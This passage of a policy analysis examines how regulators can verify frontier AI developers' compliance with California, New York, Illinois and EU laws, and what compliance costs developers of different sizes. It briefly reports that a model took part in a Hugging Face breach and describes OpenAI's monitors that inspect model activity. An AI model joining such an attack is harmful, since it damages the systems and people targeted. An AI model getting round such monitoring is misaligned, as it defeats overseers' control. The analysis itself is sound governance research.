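Penalties for false statements make lying riskier, but someone still has to discover the lie. SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and also prohibits large ones from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects a developer whose honest forecast turns out to be wrong.

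The prohibition has gaps. A false start date or dataset size may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. Fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied would break the law without facing this penalty. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project has to persuade the state to act.

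A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a "large" developer's annual revenue. The EU can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is up to $600 million. The size of the fine matters less if false information is unlikely to be discovered.

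### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal information that can't be calculated, such as a test result that managers left out of a report. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

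Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports from employees. The company has to give the employee monthly updates and brief its officers and directors at least every quarter, except any the employee has accused.

A covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

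An engineer who knows that the company has understated its training compute may not be a covered employee, because running a cluster is different from managing safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer who reports a violation to the authorities, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection. Contractors have less protection because SB 53's new provisions refer only to employees. The list of protected recipients also leaves out journalists, who have publicized much of what is known about these companies.

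Whistleblowing costs the state little and is hard for companies to anticipate. But it depends on someone knowing about a problem and being willing to risk their career to report it. A year without tips could mean that companies complied or that violations went unreported.

### Records from cloud providers

A cloud company has to keep billing records of which chips a customer rented and for how long. An official could use those records to repeat the earlier arithmetic without relying entirely on the developer's figures.

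If 16,384 of the chips in the example ran for 64 days, the invoice would show about 25 million chip-hours. At 20% to 60% of peak speed, that is 1.8 × 10^25 to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A customer that claimed to have used only 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, would have to explain why its chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed.

A cloud provider's invoice doesn't show what the chips were used for, and a developer could truthfully say that half of them were serving users. A developer could also divide its work among several providers so that none saw the whole training run. The largest developers own some of their data centres, so those sites have no independent supplier to ask. SB 53 doesn't require cloud companies to report anything, and a provider that has invested in its customer has little reason to report voluntarily.

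### Independent assessors

An assessor can examine the evidence behind a report, including test transcripts and internal logs that outsiders would otherwise never see. But it is hard to find assessors who understand the technology and don't depend on the company they are assessing.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows how hard that is. METR used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a model, and OpenAI provided them free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR therefore relied on OpenAI for its tools as well as its access. This doesn't show that the findings were biased, and companies pay their financial auditors too.

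California has started to set rules for assessors through two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider these organizations' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The organizations may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

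*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the audit framework as voluntary, and the statute expressly rules out making an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model. Developers still have an incentive to get one, because if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

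AB 1405 regulates people who audit whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. The agency must open a public register of these auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell such audits. They cannot audit a company if a financial or business interest would impair their independence, and anyone can report them for misconduct.

Before passing the bill, the legislature relaxed one of these rules, which in an earlier version barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company later therefore still has a reason to please it.

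Illinois law requires major frontier developers to undergo an audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. California's criteria are due the same day and its register a year later, so Illinois cannot rely on either when the first audits begin.

According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills. It argued that the state was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to fragmentation. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by directing the agency, where practicable, to follow existing audit standards and accept equivalent reports prepared for other purposes. OpenAI supported both bills while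 asking Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

A lack of audit methods may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of rules. The Institute for Security and Technology examined the framework that OpenAI proposed in June and found that its audits relied on things that do not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control and a body of certified assessors. The institute expects these to take several years to build. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but judging whether those tests were good enough is much harder.

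Ziosi reaches a similar conclusion in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53. According to the report, California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over all the work of AI research and might then advance extremely fast. Recursive self-improvement would also weaken some of the checks described here, because with fewer people doing the research, fewer employees would know enough to contradict a false report.

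Since finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. This suggests that the pool of experts is small, so strict independence rules could exclude many of the people best qualified to do the assessments.

Audits remain a proposal at the federal level. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft and the FRONTIER Act would both provide for independent audits, but Congress has passed neither.

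### Proving that a training run happened as described

Researchers have also looked for ways to check a training run without trusting the developer's account or an auditor's judgement. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which a developer saves checkpoints so that someone else can repeat parts of the training. Yonadav Shavit extended the idea in 2023 to large clusters, with chips that keep their own records. In simplified form, his scheme works like this:

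1. At intervals, each chip calculates a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. A fingerprint is a short number that would change if the weights changed but does not reveal them. The chip stores it in a log that its owner cannot alter.
2. The developer keeps the matching checkpoints, the training data in the order the model saw them, and the training code.
3. After the run, inspectors choose chips at random, read their logs and check that the fingerprints match the developer's checkpoints.
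4. The inspectors pick some short stretches of training and repeat them, starting from one checkpoint and seeing whether they arrive at the next.
5. If a log contains a fingerprint that no declared run can explain, the inspectors have evidence that the developer trained something it did not report.

Repeating only a sample of the training run keeps the cost down. If a developer saved 640 evenly spaced checkpoints during the 64-day run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, each stretch between them would last 2.4 hours. Repeating 30 stretches would take less than 5% of the original compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so this would cost roughly $1.2 million.

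If the developer had falsified a tenth of the stretches, a random sample of 30 would include at least one false stretch about 96% of the time. If it had falsified only one, perhaps to hide a batch of forbidden data, the sample would include it only about 5% of the time. The scheme is therefore much better at exposing a large false claim about total compute than at finding one bad dataset.

Checking a developer's logs by repeating its calculations also has practical problems. Chips can produce slightly different results when repeating a calculation, so inspectors have to accept a near match, which leaves some room for cheating. Inspectors also need access to the weights and data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets, and would probably have to work inside a facility that both sides trust. They can't use the logs to check chips they don't know exist, so somebody has to keep track of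 who owns the chips.

In a 2025 review of ways to verify international agreements on AI, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could eventually check large-scale training through several largely independent methods, but that some of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested. Some of the methods relied on people, including whistleblowers, rather than hardware.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires this kind of proof, and a domestic authority needs it less. In a lawsuit, California's attorney general can demand cluster logs and question engineers under oath. A government that wants to check a training run in another country can usually do neither, so the scheme would be most useful there.

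## What compliance costs and who bears most of it

Repeating 30 stretches of a training run would cost about $1.2 million, but no law requires anyone to pay for that. Nobody has published a measurement of how much developers spend on the duties already in force. The available figures are forecasts, and the most detailed ones are for rules that never took effect.

### Separating compliance from safety work

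A compliance cost is spending that the developer would not have made without the law. If a company was already going to test whether its new model could help someone make biological weapons, the test is not a compliance cost, even if the law then requires a report on it. Paying staff to write the report is a compliance cost, unless the company would have published the same results in a system card anyway.

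Leading developers did much of this work before any statute required it. METR dates the first published safety policies to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments. A California Senate press release describes SB 53 as codifying voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field". The findings in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, call safety frameworks an industry best practice but state that some developers provide too little information.

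OpenAI's two frameworks help separate the costs of legal compliance from those of voluntary safety work. The *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal compute thresholds, while the older *Preparedness Framework* does not and also applies where the company's practices "go beyond current legal requirements". The compliance costs are those of writing the governance framework, keeping the two consistent, and running any assessments that only the governance framework requires. If the Midas Project is right that the *Preparedness Framework* omits loss of control, tests for that risk are also compliance costs.

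It is hard to separate the spending a law causes from what a company would have spent anyway, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the law. It may have hired testers in 2024 because it expected a statute in 2026. Companies also have reasons to classify the same spending differently at different times. A company fighting a bill can count its existing safety team as a cost of regulation, or cite the same team as proof that the bill is unnecessary.

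### Which costs are fixed

| Cost | What it pays for | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | Working out which laws apply, and when | Mostly fixed; rises with each new jurisdiction or amendment |
| Record-keeping systems | Compute register, provenance records, test logs | Mostly fixed, with a little more for each training run |
| Staff time for reports | Frameworks, notices, model reports, periodic summaries | Partly fixed; model reports grow with the number of models |
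| Risk tests | Testers, specialists and computation | With the number of models and their capability |
| Outside assessors | Fees, and the staff who help the assessors | With the number of audits and the models' capability |
| Security | Protecting weights and test environments | Mostly with capability |
| Delay | Idle chips and lost sales | With the size of the run and the expected revenue |
| Exposure to lawsuits | Lawyers, fines and settlements | With the number of published promises and the models' capability |

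The checklist that Davis Wright Tremaine gives its clients for New York shows why much of the cost is fixed. A company should check whether its compute and revenue bring it under the act. It needs a procedure for telling an ordinary bug from a critical safety incident before the 72-hour deadline passes, and a system for keeping unredacted documents for five years. It might also ask the state to accept less frequent summaries of internal-use risks. A company with one frontier model has to do nearly all of this, and the work does not grow in proportion to the number of models.

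Complying with a second state's law adds less cost than complying with the first. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially harmonized, so a developer can write one framework for all three and adopt the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. New York also accepts a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required information. In Europe, companies that follow the Code of Practice can comply more simply and with more legal certainty, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. That should reduce their legal bills, although following the Code also takes work.

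New York also requires large frontier developers to pay pro rata shares of the state's cost of administering its act. Nobody knows the amount yet, but California's budget forecasts suggest a scale. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's August 2025 analysis of an earlier version of *SB 53* estimated that California's Department of Justice would need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. If New York's office also cost $2 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 a year. The California analysis doesn't estimate what developers themselves would spend.

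Delay could cost more than all the paperwork. An unfinished report can hold up a release, and a late risk test can hold up training, even though the disclosure duties do not make a developer wait for permission. At Erben and colleagues' price of roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the 64-day run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $25 million, or $390,000 a day. A two-week delay would therefore cost the developer about $5.5 million if the chips sat idle, and less if it could use them for other work.

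### The Commerce Department's hours

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the quarterly federal reports proposed in 2024 would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, but did not convert the hours into dollars (Federal Register, 2024). It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and concluded that the rule would have no significant impact on small companies.

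*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, divides the total of 5,000 hours by 15 companies to get 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work. But 15 was the top of the bureau's range for the number of companies reporting. If only five had reported, the average would have been 1,000 hours each.

The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart tested the figure by asking three language models to act as compliance officers at a company subject to the rule. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure per company, and Grok's was only 14% above it. Claude's was more than three times as high, but it would match the bureau's 5,000-hour total if four or five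 companies had reported. The results for this rule therefore don't support Rinehart's conclusion that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official sources.

The method's basic weakness is that no company ever filed the quarterly reports, so the models had no timesheets to work from and their estimates cannot be checked against a true value. The models produced plausible numbers from their training text and the prompt. Even agreement among all three would not have shown that the estimates were accurate, because the models might have learned from similar text. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check. The bureau had already sent companies a mandatory one-off survey in January 2024 and could have obtained better evidence by asking how long their answers took.

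Official estimates can be too low. For risk assessments under California's privacy rules, the state allowed 120 hours in the first year, while Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580. Those AI estimates have the same weakness, and ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours includes the official figure. A 2018 Government Accountability Office review, which Rinehart also cites, is firmer evidence and found errors in both directions. One agency had underestimated the burden of a form by as much as $270 million, and another estimate was more than 12 million hours too high.

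Even the highest figures are small for a company training a frontier model. Claude's 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000 at $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in California's privacy assessment, and about $450,000 at $395, the highest hourly rate Rinehart uses. Peko Wan, who runs the crypto-payments company Pundi X, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the proposal's threshold, costs about $70 million at the price from Erben and colleagues, so the top of Wan's range is about 1.2% of the cost of one run.

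All these estimates concern reporting. The bureau would have asked for the results of safety tests, but its estimate of 5,000 hours covered only the survey, not the tests.

### What it costs to test a model

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the most detailed estimate that includes testing. It priced the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were stricter than other versions then under negotiation. The EU did not adopt the law in that form, so the figures are a historical estimate.

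| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

For internal tests, The Future Society assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries, working for three months on the smallest model and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. It assumed that outside experts would charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month, for one month on most models and three on the largest. It added €30,000 in flat fees, based on what certification costs for products such as cars and medical devices. It also assumed that the chance of a model failing and needing a second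 evaluation rose from 10% at 10^24 FLOP to 90% at 10^26. The documentation figure came mainly from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which dealt with high-risk AI systems.

On these assumptions, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the cost of compliance by only 72%. The developer of the smallest model therefore pays less in euros than the developer of the largest, but 19 times as much as a share of its investment.

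The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. For GPT-4, The Future Society included the purchase of chips and networking equipment and a year's salaries, for a total of €457 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes an Epoch AI estimate of $41 million for the training run alone. The same compliance cost, about €1.03 million, is 0.2% of the investment but 2.7% of the cost of the run. For a single model, 0.2% is too low because the company will use the chips again, and 2.7% is too high because it leaves out researchers' pay.

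The estimate for internal tests also covers only salaries. Testers now give models long tasks with many tools, and the computation is expensive. METR used $400,000 in API credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach, nearly as much as The Future Society allowed for the whole outside evaluation of the largest model. Investigating a breach differs from evaluating a new model, but the comparison suggests the 2023 figure is now too low. No developer has published the full cost of testing one frontier model for risks.

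Estimates for other kinds of AI are a poor substitute for frontier-specific ones, because the work of documenting a model doesn't grow in proportion to the price of its chips. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could take up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Applying the 17% to a $1 billion training run would give a compliance cost of $170 million, more than a hundred times The Future Society's figure for its largest model, but neither estimate supports that conclusion.

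Nobody can yet measure the cost of the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders with deep access to non-public information should judge a developer's practices against relevant standards and verify its safety claims. Providing that access takes up the developer's staff time. The Future Society calculates that the staff who assist evaluators cost about €34,000 a month, more than the evaluators' daily fees for the month. An auditor's invoice would therefore cover less than half of the monthly cost, excluding flat fees.

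### What OpenAI spends on monitoring

Developers have published a few figures for safety work itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, which developers do on a large scale during reinforcement learning as well as for customers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need much more computation.

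OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tightening security, but gave no dollar figure.

If a developer spent $50 million running models during training and tests, monitoring all those runs at OpenAI's rate would cost $10 million, more than six times the cost The Future Society gives for its largest model. No law requires OpenAI to monitor at this level, so this is not a compliance cost for OpenAI. But it suggests that making a powerful model safe costs far more than reporting on it, and that extending a legal duty from disclosure to precautions would make it much more expensive.

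### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how fixed costs affect developers of different sizes:

compliance share = F / T + v

F is the fixed cost, T is the developer's spending on training, and v is the cost that grows with training, as a fraction of T. The figures below are invented and assume that F is $5 million and v is 1%, both much higher than The Future Society's estimates.

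| Developer | Training spend | Fixed cost | Variable cost | Total | Share of training spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million | 1.5% |
| Small | $50 million | $5 million | $0.5 million | $5.5 million | 11% |
| Small, reusing templates | $50 million | $2 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | 5% |
| Small, with templates and fewer duties | $50 million | $0.25 million | $0.5 million | $0.75 million | 1.5% |

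Under the same rules, the small developer's share is more than seven times the large one's. Templates reduce the gap, because a newcomer can study other companies' published frameworks or start from METR's sample. But it cannot copy another company's test results, and it still has to decide which thresholds suit its own models. The two shares would be equal only if the small developer's fixed cost fell to $250,000, which probably means the law would have to require less of it.

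Large developers can also spread the fixed cost over more models. If the developer in the example trained four $1 billion models in a year under a single framework, its share would fall to about 1.1%.

At Erben and colleagues' price, $50 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU threshold but below the one in the three states, so the small developer would owe the European duties but not the American ones. It will not stay exempt for long on the same budget. If the price of compute fell by 30%, $50 million would buy slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, which is above the states' threshold.

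Even the hypothetical cost of $15 million is tiny for the largest companies. Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. At that rate, the two companies together take in $15 million about every 80 minutes.

### Four developers compared

A leading laboratory with a safety team will probably pay the most in dollars. By 2028 it will be subject to the full set of duties in Europe and all three states. It releases more models than its smaller rivals, so it must write more reports, and watchdogs can check whether it keeps each promise it publishes. But it already employs testers and lawyers and publishes system cards, so a delayed release or a lawsuit would cost it more than the staff time.

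Suppose a newcomer has raised $2 billion, has no revenue and is about to start its first training run, of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. New York's statute, like California's, covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, so once New York's is in effect, the company comes under both laws on the first day of the run. With revenue below $500 million, it has to publish a short transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents, but it needs no framework and pays no New York fee. If it intends to sell in Europe, it also faces the duties for systemic-risk models, whatever its revenue. It has to build the compute register, the testing team and the incident procedure from scratch.

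The newcomer's costs could then rise sharply. If its revenue passed $500 million in 2027, it would owe frameworks and internal-use summaries in California and New York from 1 January 2028, along with New York's disclosure statement and fee. The Illinois framework and audit duties begin on the same day. This company probably bears the heaviest burden of the four relative to the work it already does.

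An open-weight developer, which lets others download its model, pays about the same as any other developer for a notice or a framework. Testing is likely to cost it more, because outsiders can fine-tune the weights and strip out the safeguards, and a careful tester has to check what the model can do after such changes. No published estimate isolates this extra cost. Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects while missing high-performing models. The bureau's threshold was unlikely to burden volunteers in 2024, when it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and few volunteer projects could afford the $70 million training run needed to reach it. The European threshold is a more realistic concern, because a run that reaches it costs about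 a tenth as much.

A university or public project will seldom train a model large enough for the frontier duties, and New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Without that exemption, tuition fees could make a private university a large frontier developer, since the revenue test covers all gross revenue. In Europe, a public project may still owe documentation and a summary of its training data. The Swiss AI Initiative's A grade for Apertus shows that such a project can do this well, but nobody has published how many hours it took. Where a project has no compliance staff, the researchers have to do this work themselves.

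### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Critics argue that regulation benefits established companies because they can afford to comply and their challengers cannot. The argument came up again in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stronger security during development. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, said such rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He expected independent developers and start-ups to need more safety staff, monitoring technology and internal committees, all of which slow development.

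OpenAI had made much the same argument to Governor Newsom a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." According to the Senate's floor analysis of *SB 53*, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also objected that the bill would impose a heavy administrative burden on start-ups. But its letter criticised a threshold of $100 million in compute costs, which the final law replaced with 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

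The bill's sponsors replied that it would place no burden on smaller companies and would require little of large ones beyond what they already did voluntarily. That is nearly right, though a small company that trains a frontier model does have light duties. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a start-up that builds products on someone else's model has no duties under New York's law. Such start-ups are far more common than those that train frontier models.

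Compliance also adds little to the cost of entering the market. The Future Society estimated that developing a model at 10^26 FLOP cost about €2 billion, and compliance €1.4 million. Investors who can supply €2 billion will not withdraw over another €1.4 million. The cost of chips and salaries protects the leading laboratories from competitors far more than reporting requirements do.

The objection is therefore weak against the current state disclosure laws. It is stronger in Europe, where the heavier duties depend on compute rather than revenue, and stronger still against compulsory monitoring. OpenAI already pays for its monitoring system, so a law requiring one would add little to its costs but a lot to those of a competitor without one. Under SB 53's current scope, that competitor would have to be another large developer, but Kimura's warning about start-ups would apply if legislators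 later extended the duty to smaller companies. He accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

Any law modelled on what the leading developers already do will cost those developers least. Supporters say such a law levels the playing field, because a company can no longer save money by skipping tests that its rivals pay for. That argument is good when applied to a rich company that chose not to test, but less convincing for a company with $510 million in revenue and no safety team, which has to meet the same framework requirement as OpenAI.

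## How laws fit duties to a developer's size and capability

California requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a company that earned less is exempt from this duty even if it trained the same model. Legislators could instead have based the threshold on the compute used to train a model, the company's research spending, or what the finished model can do. Any threshold will cover some developers that pose little risk and leave out some that pose a lot.

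### What each test measures

California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change SB 53's cut-offs. Under the statute, as copied in AGORA, the department must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Those are good criteria for comparing possible tests of which developers are covered.

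A developer can forecast its training compute before a run, but outsiders can seldom check the figure. Compute tracks the scale of one model's training and, more loosely, its abilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Caputo (2025) argues that regulators could watch chips and roughly predict what was coming while bigger pretraining runs drove progress, but that rules built on that assumption become less effective as developers find other ways to improve models.

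Revenue is easier to establish. A company knows last year's figure before it plans this year's training, and anyone can look up a listed company's accounts. Revenue is a fair measure of who can afford to comply, but a poor measure of danger. As *More on SB 53* points out, the California test counts revenue from the whole company, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have its grocery sales counted. A laboratory can also spend billions before it sells anything. Research spending follows development more closely, though a company has to decide which salaries and chips to count, and outsiders may see only a total in its accounts.

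A test of demonstrated capability comes closest to measuring the danger. However, it cannot be used until a model has been trained, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about how to measure properties such as a tendency to deceive. They also warn that such a test gives companies a reason not to look for alarming results, because finding one would bring them under the law.

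Developers may already face a kind of capability test. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". Developers can't plan for an unpublished test. Capability works better for deciding how much a company must do once another test has brought it under the law. Safety frameworks use capability this way, requiring stronger safeguards at higher risk thresholds.

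### The cut-offs in December 2026

SB 53 bases a developer's duties on both compute and revenue. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has a few light duties, including incident reports. The framework and the summaries on internal use are required only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York's final text has the same two cut-offs. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 53 has no such limit. New York also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

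New York adds an early-stage duty for large developers. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company's owners, offices and contacts, but need not mention any model. The company must renew it at least every two years. The duty is mainly useful to outsiders because the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. SB 53 provides for no such list. Outsiders currently have to infer who is covered from incomplete data. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's tracking, from OpenAI and xAI.

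The act that Governor Pritzker signed in Illinois uses the same revenue threshold, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, uses the same compute threshold, 10^26. That version also requires a disclosure statement, renewed every year. It gives a company that first becomes large after 2027 an extra 90 days before its audit duty begins, but no extra time for the framework.

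The EU sets a lower compute threshold and no revenue floor. The AI Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply. For example, they can list fewer domains in their training-data summaries. The Act does not excuse them from the Article 52 notice.

Open-source developers get a larger concession, though not for duties that apply before release. Under Article 53 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a developer does not have to provide the technical documentation if it releases its model under a free licence and publishes the weights and information on architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, the only ones that require a notice before release.

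A provider can contest the systemic-risk label when it notifies the Commission about its model. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets the provider ask for a reassessment after six months, with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again, and by then it may have replaced the model.

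In July 2025, before any of the three states had enacted its law, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* recommended using a combination of compute, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending to determine which developers to cover. In its announcement, the company suggested, as examples, cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Covered companies would publish the framework they were currently using to develop models, but would not have to announce a training run.

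| Law or proposal | Compute test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue last year, with affiliates, for the heavier duties |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can also designate smaller models | None |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes, with no figure, alongside computing cost and test results | About $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending |
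| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | None | More than $1 billion spent on advanced AI research last year, or planned for this year |

### Four hard cases

The next table shows how the rules apply to four hypothetical developers, each of which plans to offer its model in Europe. It is based on the Commission's view that the notice can be due before release.

| Developer | Early-stage duties in California | Early-stage duties in the EU |
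|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue, training at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports | Article 52 notice; safety framework if it signed the Code |
| Company with $20 billion in revenue and no frontier model, training a hazardous model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP | None | None, unless the Commission designates the model |
| Laboratory with $300 million in revenue and a sales affiliate with $260 million, training at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Article 52 notice; safety framework if it signed the Code |
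| Foreign open-weight developer with $100 million in revenue, training at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports, if California can enforce them | Article 52 notice; safety framework if it signed the Code |

The start-up faces no penalty for breaking California's incident-reporting duty, because SB 53 fines only large frontier developers. New York and Illinois have the same gap. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers among the start-up's safety staff, so the state might hear of an incident from them.

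A spending test might not cover this company either. Its run costs about $105 million at the price used earlier. If its whole research budget is $300 million, it falls far below both Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold and Anthropic's. A spending test would matter for a well-funded newcomer with no revenue, which falls below California's revenue threshold however much it spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example would cover that newcomer in the year it planned to spend more than $1 billion.

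When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, one reason he gave was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has much the same gap. Even if a rich company with a hazardous small model also owned a frontier model, and so needed a framework under California law, it could leave the small model out because the framework applies only to frontier models. The law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require them to.

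The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, but it will seldom know about such a model before release, and no rule requires the company to disclose it earlier.

Brookings reports that some critics worry a sharp cut-off encourages companies to stay just below the compute threshold or restructure to avoid the revenue threshold. Dividing revenue between subsidiaries won't work, because SB 53 adds the developer's revenue to that of every company that controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The laboratory in the example therefore counts as having $560 million, and its owners would have to give up control of one of the two businesses to get below the threshold. SB 53 doesn't define control, so it is open to argument whether a large minority investor has it. The revenue rule also makes a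 new laboratory with no sales "large" from its first day of frontier training if a big company owns it.

A company seems more likely to escape the duties by dividing the *training* between affiliates. Suppose one affiliate pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and another continues the training with 5 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26, but neither affiliate used 10^26 itself, and SB 53 pools affiliates' revenue without expressly pooling their compute. New York and Illinois deal with this better because they define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, while SB 53's own definitions don't cover the word. A California court could still treat the affiliates as one developer, since American courts have long dealt with sham corporate structures. In Europe the split would not help, because the first affiliate's share alone is seven times the threshold.

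A simpler option for a company close to the $500 million revenue line is to book a large December contract in January, if it can legitimately do so. This may keep its revenue for the year below the line and delay the framework by twelve months.

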